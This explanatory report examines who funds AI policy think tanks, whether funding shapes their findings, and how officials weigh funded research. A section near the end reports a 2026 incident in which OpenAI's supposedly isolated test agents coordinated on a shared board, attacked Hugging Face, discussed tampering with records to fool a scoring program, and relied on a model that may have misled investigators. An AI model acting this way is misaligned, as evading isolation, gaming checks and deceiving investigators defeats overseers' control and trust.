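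Horizon depended on the same donors for its early funding. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy provided $2.9 million in initial funding. In 2023, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million for general support, according to Granted AI, a site that compiles tax filings. The site lists about $12 million in total foundation grants to Horizon, so about 98% of that money came from Good Ventures.

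Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists pay of $113,000 a year for a full fellow, plus $15,000 toward health care. At those rates, $11.8 million would cover about 92 years of a fellow's time, before office costs.

Horizon's two largest gifts in 2024 were $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations run donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts but the organization is recorded as the giver. Moskovitz and Tuna keep some of their money in such funds, but so do many other people. The filings don't show whether the $10.9 million came from Moskovitz and Tuna or from new supporters.

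Because of the fellowships, a think tank's grants also understate the support it gets from a funder. When Horizon pays a fellow at RAND or CSET, the host gains a researcher, but the money appears in Horizon's accounts.

### Governments, defense firms and companies

Most of RAND's research sponsors are public bodies. Its list for the 2025 fiscal year includes the U.S. Air Force and Army, the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the federal cybersecurity agency. The foreign sponsors include the European Commission, the defense ministries of Britain, Japan, Denmark and the Netherlands, the British department responsible for AI policy, and a research council in Qatar.

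These funders have their own interests in AI. A defense ministry may want to hear that AI is important to military strength, and it can stop commissioning work as easily as a foundation can stop giving. RAND states that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias whoever pays. That statement describes its policy, and a list of funders can't show whether money changes findings.

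CNAS is more exposed to the defense industry. According to the Quincy Institute's database, military contractors gave the 50 largest foreign policy think tanks at least $34.7 million from 2019, and CNAS got about $6.6 million of it, more than any other except the Atlantic Council. Foreign governments gave the 50 think tanks more than $110 million. These are minimum figures, because many think tanks report donations only in broad ranges and some don't name donors at all.

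The common picture of AI think tanks that depend on one billionaire's money fits CSET's first years and GovAI fairly well, but it fits CNAS poorly. A critic who worries about Open Philanthropy's grants to CNAS should also worry about Northrop Grumman's. The two funders could even support some of the same policies, such as restricting chip sales to China, for quite different reasons.

AI companies can also pay brokers directly. CSET accepts corporate money, while GovAI and IAPS say they refuse it. Published donor lists help check such statements, but they include only what an organization chose or had to report.

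### Totals for the whole network

Critics' best-known figure for total spending on catastrophic AI risk comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about what she calls the AI doom ecosystem. Fortune (2025) reports her finding that Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, used her work to argue that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI.

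By October 2026 her total had grown to $2.879 billion. This figure combines past grants with projected ones, which have not yet paid for any reports, fellows or briefings, so it can't measure influence that anyone has already had. It is also given to four digits, which is more precise than any forecast of giving could be.

Even the money already spent covers much more than policy advice. AI grants of known size to RAND, CSET, CNAS and Horizon total about $154 million, which is some 15% of $1 billion and 5% of $2.879 billion. The real share is higher because this sum omits several grants to CNAS, GovAI and IAPS, but most of the total must have gone elsewhere, for example to technical research. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives a vaguer and probably safer figure of hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, spent on persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously.

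A much larger estimate comes from a report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. According to a New York Post story about the report, a network centered on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion "publicly pledged." Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the Post's story and calls it deceptive.

The second number can be traced to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which in early 2026 valued a promise by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. Using the company's February valuation of $380 billion, Transformer estimated the promise at $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion combined. The founders did not promise the money to AI policy groups in particular, and Coefficient Giving controlled none of it.

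The $5.9 billion is also a poor measure of AI spending. Transformer's comparison implies that Coefficient Giving had given away about $4 billion in its history, and the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health. The report counted $611 million in donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organizations, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

### The Anthropic stake

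Moskovitz's 2021 investment in Anthropic was part of a $124 million funding round. When Politico asked about it in 2023, he said that any returns would go back into philanthropy and that he had invested for the same reason he gave grants, to address the safety of powerful AI.

Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million by mid-November. They own no part of OpenAI, to which they gave a $30 million grant in 2017.

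Since the move, any gains on those shares go to the couple's philanthropy rather than to the couple themselves. If the vehicle still holds all the shares, they are probably worth well over $1 billion now, given how far Anthropic's valuation has risen since. A funder whose future grants depend partly on a company's share price still has some interest in that company.

In 2023 the personal ties were closer than the financial ones. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended most of the RAND gifts, was then one of Anthropic's four directors, and Matheny was still a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. That October, Muehlhauser recommended a gift of $10.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts. Those answers address personal profit but not the two men's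 existing connection through Anthropic.

Critics quoted by Politico suspected that the network was promoting rules that would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competitors. Some of the timing is suggestive. In April 2023, the month of the first RAND gift, RAND's Jeff Alstott sent a group of policy organizations a detailed proposal for licensing AI developers. He asked recipients not to post it publicly online and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND's spokesperson said the proposal wasn't final and denied that the gifts had influenced RAND's advice.

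Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners." His opposition weakens the suspicion that Anthropic's friends were promoting licensing on the company's behalf. The suspicion is better supported for OpenAI, whose chief executive favored licensing, though Moskovitz had no shares in that company.

### New money from the AI companies

Anthropic's stock market listing has made these questions more urgent. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Reports of more than $107 billion, such as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), also count $26 billion of shares sold privately to companies including Google, Microsoft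 and Nvidia.

The shares sold for $83 and closed the first day at about $97. At that price, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values the company at $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive. The $2 trillion in some headlines was a brief peak during the day.

Anthropic's co-founders together own about 10% of the company. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites a Reuters calculation that their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Their promise to give away 80% would be worth close to $120 billion, about three times Transformer's estimate from earlier in the year. Moskovitz and the Good Ventures foundation together had about $21 billion in late 2025. But the founders have so far sold only about 23 million shares, for about $1.9 billion, and their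 promise doesn't commit them to a date or a cause.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger made this projection conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. OpenAI has yet to do so and is reportedly considering 2027. The $40 billion would also be spread across all the causes that rich AI employees care about, including hospitals and universities, so only part of it would reach AI policy.

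Even a small fraction would change the field. One percent of $40 billion is $400 million a year, nearly 30 times what CSET got annually from Open Philanthropy. It could reduce the dependence on one funder that critics complain about, since thousands of Anthropic employees would make their own decisions. But many may make similar ones. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for a single effective altruism conference, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, as it discloses.)

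The new donors would also have a more direct interest in AI regulation than Moskovitz had. A personal gift from an Anthropic founder wouldn't obviously violate GovAI's ban on money from for-profit companies, as GovAI has described it, or IAPS's policy of accepting only philanthropic money. A think tank could follow its own funding rules and still get most of its budget from people whose wealth depends on how governments regulate one company.

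It would also be exposed to a fall in AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily invested in AI, in which case the old and new donors would have less to give at the same time. Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. Even if the risk were lower, though, a think tank would still have to pay its researchers.

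## Does funding change what brokers study and conclude?

Grant records show that Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of CSET's early work and perhaps much of RAND's work on AI. They can't show whether the research would have come out differently with someone else's money. People who argue about this tend to run together four claims:

- *Dictation.* The funder tells a think tank what to conclude.
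- *Agenda-setting.* The funder decides which questions researchers study, and leaves the answers to them.
- *Avoidance.* Nobody gives an instruction, but staff steer clear of findings that might cost them the next grant.
- *Selection.* The funder gives to people who already agree with it, and they go on writing what they would have written anyway.

Think tanks usually respond only to the claim that funders dictate their work. RAND's spokesperson told Politico that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes," and CSET's said the center has complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. Both statements could be true even if a funder shaped the work by choosing the topic or the people who did it.

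Each claim calls for different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | Why it is hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation | Emails, edited drafts or contract terms; a report that the think tank withheld after the funder objected | The documents are private |
| Agenda-setting | Topics that shift after a grant, or that differ from those of similar organizations with other funders | Topics also shift because the world changes |
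| Avoidance | Findings that appear in a draft but not in the published version; staff who admit to it anonymously; grantees who lost money after an unwelcome finding | Nobody can read a report that no one wrote |
| Selection | Writing from before the grant that matches writing from after it; applicants who disagreed and got nothing | Funders rarely publish their rejections |

Suppose a foundation supports ten researchers, and two years later all ten write that AI could cause a catastrophe. Any of the four claims could explain this, or the researchers could be right. If eight had written the same thing before the grant, selection explains most of the agreement. If only two had, something changed the other eight, possibly the money or two years of new AI models. The best comparison would be with researchers whom the foundation narrowly turned down, because they saw the same models but didn't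 get the money.

### Company money in drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsor effects, partly because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes how researchers usually collect trials of one type of treatment, group them by funder and compare their results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review led by Andreas Lundh, combined 75 papers of this kind, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

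Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independently funded studies reached favorable conclusions, about two thirds of industry-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

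Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. The industry's studies did about as well as others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often (0.70 to 0.98). If the conclusions of nine in ten independent studies fit their data, only about three in four of the industry's would.

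So the sponsor probably influences a trial before it starts, when someone decides what to compare, and after it ends, when someone writes it up. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own products, or a different dose of the same drug. Even if such a trial is run flawlessly, it doesn't test whether a competitor's drug works better.

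In the same paper's example of agenda-setting, 40% of the research projects that the food industry sponsored looked at lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, and 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if each exercise study were accurate, a reader of the whole collection would think that exercise mattered more than food.

Nobody assigned funders to trials at random, so these comparisons may reflect a selection effect if companies sponsor the drugs they most expect to work. The pattern also isn't universal. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts eleven studies of the question, five of which found a link between sponsorship and positive results.

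### Company gifts and comments on federal rules

Think tanks advise on rules, so nonprofits that do the same are a closer comparison. When a US agency proposes a rule, anyone can send comments, and the agency has to consider them. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from the foundations of large American companies to see whether a nonprofit behaves differently just after it gets a company's money.

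In an average year, a given company and a given nonprofit had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule. If the company had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before, the chance was 0.133 percentage points, or 76%, higher. This estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, so a long-standing agreement between the two can't explain it. With further controls for how active each side was in a given year, the increase was 46%. Donations made the year after the comments showed no such association, which counts against the idea that companies were rewarding nonprofits for past help.

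Bertrand and colleagues then used software to measure how similarly the comments were worded. After a gift, the nonprofit's comment was 6.1% of a standard deviation closer to the company's than at other times for the same pair. The effect is small, and its 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 13%, so it is weaker evidence than the result about which rules nonprofits chose to address. Agencies also seemed to pay attention, as their discussion of a final rule followed a company's comment more closely when the company's recent grantees had commented too.

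The study allows for two explanations, which match two of the four claims fairly well. The nonprofits may have changed what they said in return for the money. Or companies may have looked for nonprofits that already agreed with them on an upcoming rule, and paid to amplify their views. This kind of selection can still mislead a regulator who doesn't know about the gift, because she takes the nonprofit's decision to comment as a sign of independent concern.

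Court filings and leaked documents give clearer examples of dictation, avoidance and selection:

- Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million to an anti-obesity group, and its chief health officer edited the group's mission statement and had a say in choosing its leaders. This is about as close to dictation as the public record gets.
- The St. Louis branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, lost its regular grant from Peabody Coal after criticizing coal to the Environmental Protection Agency. A branch that hears of this may keep quiet next time, and nobody would need to ask it to.
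- In 1994 the Mobil Foundation's staff listed the "Benefits to Mobil" of each grant. They supported a Harvard center on risk analysis because its approach would lead to cheaper regulation. The center's researchers presumably believed in that approach already, so this was selection.

Research and policy nonprofits commented more than others, but gifts seemed less likely to prompt their comments. This is mildly reassuring for think tanks, though the result was at best marginally significant. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that only about 6.3% of corporate giving may be politically motivated.

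### A funder with nothing to sell

Neither set of numbers applies directly to a foundation like Open Philanthropy. A drug company loses money when its trial fails, but a foundation should be glad to learn that catastrophic AI risk is small, because it can then move its money to malaria or housing. However, its program officers may have spent ten years on AI risk, and they and the researchers they fund have some reason to hope the subject stays important. Even without a financial motive, people also check a finding less carefully when it fits what they sincerely believe.

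A favorable conclusion is also hard to define. For a drug company, it means that the drug works. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether tighter regulation would help, so for much of its grantmaking it had no particular law for grantees to favor. If its money biases research, the most likely result is that reports treat catastrophic risk as serious while their authors still disagree about what to do.

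Regulators can discount a funding tie only if they know about it. Open Philanthropy published many of its grants, while the gifts that Bertrand's team studied were hard to trace. But CSET needed Open Philanthropy's money to operate, whereas a nonprofit with one grant from a bank can manage without it.

The lesson from medicine that probably applies best is that a study's result can depend on the comparison it uses. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot helps people plan a crime. The chatbot will look dangerous if she compares people who have it with people who have nothing, but it may look harmless if the second group can use the internet. Both experiments could be honest and well run, and a funder who preferred one answer would only have to support a researcher who preferred the design likely to produce it.

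To test this directly for AI policy, researchers could collect reports on the same question from think tanks with and without the funder's money, hide the authors' names, and have readers rate how dangerous each report makes AI look. The critics in the next three sections offer no such test and rely instead on evidence about grants, careers and timing.

### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

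Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that the network's concern with speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing." She worried that lawmakers would neglect AI's existing harms, including bias, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest. If so, time spent on extinction risk would leave less for discrimination.

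This claim is about agenda-setting, and it could be true even if no report is wrong. RAND's spokesperson replied, correctly, that analysts can discuss both kinds of risk at once, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress. CSET's spokesperson said that some of its researchers emphasize current harms, and Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that it funded many groups that don't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. A count of hearings and bills on each subject, before and after the money arrived, would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

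Raji also feared that the experts whom Open Philanthropy funded would promote licensing, which only large companies could afford. She had some grounds for this, because RAND's Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott and CNAS's Paul Scharre had all supported licensing by then. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models impose costs on the richest companies, not on start-ups. They were describing different kinds of rules. A license that every new competitor has to obtain protects the companies that already have one, while a reporting duty that applies only to the largest developers doesn't. Biden's order and California's SB 53 both used reporting rather than licensing, and SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to large companies, so events have supported Levine's argument on this point more than Raji's.

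### Whether the network is coordinated

David Sacks made a stronger accusation when he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires for Americans' distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways, including their press, politics and recent economic growth, that the gap is weak evidence about philanthropy's influence.

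Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better way to test the accusation. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers these donors talk about. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, we would expect the public to share the donors' fears. Sacks also relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of organizations, but organizations can use similar language without acting together.

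The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleges a premeditated campaign in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The newspaper traces what followed:

- Two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident, a congressman introduced a bill in response.
- Within a week of the disclosure, 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to slow the field down. Two nonprofits with ties to effective altruism helped organize it.
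- Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, published a report on the incident on August 26.
- An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a public warning. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted it.
- On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development.

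The newspaper shows that many of these people had worked at the same organizations or taken money from the same donors. But almost everyone in this field has such ties, so we would expect to find them whether or not anyone was coordinating. An alarming event would also produce the same sequence by itself. Coxon's interview suggests that he had planned his publicity, which is common when someone resigns in protest. To show that a funder directed the campaign, the newspaper would need messages or grant conditions, and it presents neither. It also has to explain why Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have their own quarrels with this movement, endorsed Amodei's essay.

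Some of those involved surely coordinated, since collecting 1,300 signatures requires it, but advocacy groups of every kind organize letters and brief reporters. The dispute is over whether the experts who supplied the evidence were independent of the people who used it, so the METR and Redwood report deserves a close look.

### Whether the field is too narrow

In *The Flood*, Leicht writes as someone who wants AI safety policy to succeed. He argues that only a handful of organizations in Washington can spend the money about to come from AI companies' employees, that most of them think alike about tactics, and that they have a strong incentive to guard their position.

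Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the strictest state laws on advanced AI into federal law and increased funding for the government's evaluation center. In exchange, it would have blocked many state laws on AI development. Leicht considers the safety gains real, but the main safety groups rejected the bill, and one ran advertisements against Trahan that hardly mentioned safety. He thinks a politician who watched this would hesitate to propose a compromise.

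Leicht admits he liked the bill, and he gives the other side's reasons fairly. The groups expected a better offer later, and they had allied with labor unions and child safety campaigners who would never have accepted the exchange. He calls neither choice unreasonable, but he objects that everyone made the same one.

This is close to the opposite of what Raji predicted. By Leicht's account, the safety groups had allied themselves so closely with people worried about present harms that they turned down a law on catastrophic risk. The groups he describes are also campaigners, not think tanks like RAND or CSET. The Stanford Review reports that Anthropic, rather than Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of the network around the group that ran the advertisements. So a field can become narrow even when no single foundation is behind it, if a few organizations start early and then attract most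 of the later money.

### The case for the funder

Defenders say first that hardly anyone else was funding this work. CSET's other foundation donors gave little by comparison. Without Open Philanthropy's grants, officials who wanted public research on chip supply chains in 2022 would probably have had much less of it and would have had to rely more on the chip companies. Defenders who argue this concede that the funder set the agenda, but say there would otherwise have been none.

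This answer is good for 2019 but gets weaker as other funders appear. It also defends the decision to fund the research more than the research itself. An official may be glad that someone studied chip smuggling and still want to know whether the estimate of smuggled chips is too high.

The second defense is that shared views don't prove control. As Adelstein told Roytburg, the fact that some wealthy people consider a risk serious "isn't an argument against it." This is correct, and it rebuts much of the criticism, including most of what Sacks said. If a researcher believed in 2015 that AI was dangerous and accepted a grant in 2019, the grant didn't cause the belief.

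A funder's choice of whom to support can mislead an official even if it doesn't change any individual report. Suppose experts are evenly divided on whether AI systems will soon be able to help terrorists, and a foundation funds only those who think they will. The official receives ten careful reports, all reaching that conclusion. She would have received the same ten if 80 percent of experts had thought the opposite, so she can't infer from their agreement what experts in general think. She can still learn from the evidence in each report.

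### RAND's studies of biological attacks

RAND's work on biology allows a more direct check, because one finding was presumably not what a funder worried about AI would have expected. In May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Matheny a large grant to spend on biosecurity. Eight months later, RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) gave policy readers the result of the experiment Alstott had been unable to discuss with the Senate. Access to a language model had made no significant difference to the teams' attack plans, and RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk."

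This is evidence against dictation and avoidance. RAND chose the harder comparison, in which the chatbot had to help more than the internet alone. It published a result weaker than what Alstott had told the Senate four months earlier, and put that result at the top of its newsletter. Effective altruists publicized it too. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the movement's main forum, treated the negative result as important to share, after the writer's newsletter had passed on earlier and more worrying claims.

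The evidence has limits, though. A finding that current models are harmless may not have been very unwelcome to a funder worried mainly about future ones. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also noted that RAND had recruited only 15 groups, and wrote that neither this study nor a similar experiment should count as conclusive. If a researcher divided 15 teams into groups of seven and eight and scored their plans, she would have an 80% chance of detecting the model's effect only if it raised the average score by about one and a half standard deviations, which is a very large effect. She would usually miss a moderate but real benefit.

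RAND's later work reached more worrying conclusions. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide a motivated user toward developing biological weapons. In a June 2025 preprint of the paper, they argued that existing safety assessments underestimate the danger. RAND received several more gifts from Open Philanthropy between the two studies, so a critic could say that it had adopted its funder's view.

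Other explanations fit at least as well:

- The technology changed. The 2024 study tested models from 2023, and companies released much more capable ones over the next two years.
- The method changed. The first study was an experiment with a comparison group, while RAND published the second as a "perspective," in which experts argue from examples. The two could disagree even about the same model.
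- The authors changed. Greg McKelvey had already co-written Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, a comment in the journal Nature, so he held this concern before he wrote the 2025 paper.

The change of authors is a small example of selection. RAND's published position on the subject shifted partly because different people were writing about it, which didn't require anyone to pressure McKelvey. But the concern wasn't limited to researchers with philanthropic money. Pannu and colleagues describe tests at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, of how well an OpenAI model could assist with biological research.

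RAND could distinguish between these explanations by repeating its 2024 experiment with newer models and more teams, keeping the same comparison. If the teams with a model now did clearly better than those without one, improved technology would explain most of the change. If they didn't, readers would have reason to trust the second paper less. An official who has read only one of the two papers should know about the other, since both came out under RAND's name less than two years apart.

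### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

The METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face attack is a harder test, because its authors had closer ties to the funder and their findings were more alarming. In that report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

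Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, contracted with METR for the investigation. According to Stan, Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The Stanford Review reports that Cotra used to work for Coefficient Giving. Stan worries that if AI companies' valuations determine how much donors can give, those valuations will also determine how much outside scrutiny the companies face.

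The report includes several details that make the agents look less threatening, which is not what we would expect if these ties had slanted it. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents mainly wanted to understand how an automated program was scoring their test. In the cases the investigators saw where agents discussed tampering with their own records, the agents were trying to fool that program, not people. The tampering they found was small in scale. Wijk and colleagues also warn that the AI models they used to analyze the records may have exaggerated how skillful and well coordinated the agents were. Cotra published her more alarmed reading separately, in a personal essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and stated that it didn't represent her employer or the other investigators.

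The company under investigation had far more control over the work than the funder did:

- OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed to seven questions. These left out how well its safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and whether similar incidents had happened before.
- OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and the investigators changed some of their emphasis and tone after its comments. They kept the right to tell readers if it had removed something important, and said that it hadn't, apart from the places they marked.
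- OpenAI supplied the records. The investigators couldn't search its systems themselves or put questions to the main model involved.
- OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of another of its models for the analysis, at a cost they put at about $400,000.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected to these terms. They wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. The terms seem a more serious threat to the report's independence than Redwood's grant. A philanthropic grant may even help, because an investigator who doesn't need OpenAI's money can risk offending it.

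Others have confirmed the basic facts. Hugging Face, the victim, published its own timeline of the attack, and OpenAI admitted, against its own interest, that its agents were responsible. OpenAI also released a technical report at the same time as the investigators released theirs, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work, so it is not fully independent confirmation of their findings.

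The details have less support. The software developer Simon Willison, in Willison (2026), found that OpenAI's report mostly repeated what the company had said at a security conference in August, and that the biggest revelation in the outside report was the number of agents involved. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* likewise notes that it has figures that the earlier accounts lacked. OpenAI saw those figures before publication and would presumably have corrected any that made it look worse than it should. That is some support, though it falls short of a second count. (The figures have already started to drift, since Axios wrote of "thousands" of agents on the board.)

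The findings about the agents' motives are the least certain. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work, expected that they had missed others, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had sent each one. But nobody outside OpenAI has repeated the analysis of why the agents acted as they did. A second team, preferably with a different funder and a different company's model, could do so from the same records if OpenAI gave it access.

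## Does knowing the funder change whom officials believe?

A think tank that does sound research can still lose an official's trust when she learns who paid for it. Several randomized experiments have tested how much the names of authors and funders matter. Most participants were doctors, economists or members of the public, but one series tested government policy staff.

### The name on the report

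Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, gave policy staff in the provincial government excerpts from research by academics, think tanks and advocacy groups on the minimum wage and on income splitting (letting couples share income to reduce their tax). Half of the staff saw the real authors' names. For the other half, Doberstein switched the names at random but left the text unchanged. Everyone rated each excerpt on a four-point scale from "not credible at all" to "very credible."

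Doberstein published the experiment in a journal in 2017 and described the results that year in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*. A report by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest average rating of the minimum wage excerpts when it was correctly credited. The odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300% when he credited it to University of Toronto academics instead. When he credited a paper by Toronto economists to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

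Changes in odds can sound larger than they are, so the examples here convert them to percentages, using invented starting figures. If 30% of staff found the Fraser report at least somewhat credible under its own name, quadrupling the odds would raise that to about 63%. If 80% found the Toronto paper credible, a 68% fall in the odds would leave 56%. The effect is large from most starting points.

Overall, staff rated academic research highest, think tanks second and advocacy groups last. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016) reports the same ranking from a larger sample of 701 policy analysts in four provinces. Doberstein thinks it is sensible for analysts to be wary of groups whose findings always fit the group's ideology, but that analysts may rely so much on a source's name that they neglect its evidence.

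Doberstein changed the author rather than the funder. Replacing "Fraser Institute" with "University of Toronto" changes the authors' apparent expertise and politics at once, so we can't tell which the analysts cared about. He also suggests that a few think tanks have no obvious ideology, and RAND might count as one. One foundation paid for nearly all of CSET's early work, but CSET could even benefit from the preference for academics because it belongs to Georgetown. Officials who trust the university's name may not ask who funds the center.

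The messenger's identity can affect officials' interest in evidence even when the messenger has no political reputation. Hawkins, in *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, describes a trial that tested ways to interest more than 2,000 Peruvian officials in a website summarizing over 400 studies. The officials preferred American students to Peruvian ones as messengers by a wide margin. Telling them that others were interested had no effect, which is mild evidence against the idea that a think tank's reputation is self-reinforcing. But the trial measured interest in the evidence, and officials may still reject research that interests them.

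### Doctors and funding disclosures

For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of three invented drug trials to 503 American internists, of whom 269 responded. They randomly varied whether each trial had strong, middling or weak methods, and whether the summary disclosed funding from a drug company, disclosed funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding.

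The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times higher after a trial with strong methods than after one with middling methods. Company funding cut the odds by about a third compared with no disclosure, and by about half compared with NIH funding. Quality therefore mattered more than funding, but according to Medical Xpress (2012), Kesselheim said that doctors marked down good and bad company-funded studies by similar amounts. The company-funded version also gave the lead author a personal financial tie, which may explain part of the markdown.

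This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who wrote that a trial's rigor, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility" (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). NEJM's editor agreed in an editorial called "Believe the Data." *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a reply on the journal's own blog, defended the doctors. The doctors had some reason to be skeptical, since company-sponsored trials favor the sponsor's product more often than other trials do.

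Two European experiments found no clear penalty. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) had 395 Dutch psychiatrists assess an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. Those who read that a drug company had paid for the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 on a ten-point scale, and those who read nothing about funding rated it at 4.76. When asked later whether a drug company can influence a study's results, the psychiatrists' average agreement was 8.0 out of 10, but they hadn't applied this belief to the trial.

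In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested summaries of 75 real company-funded trials on 354 French general practitioners. Adding both the funder and the authors' financial ties to the summaries lowered the doctors' confidence by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4). They designed the study to detect only a large effect, so their result does not rule out a modest one.

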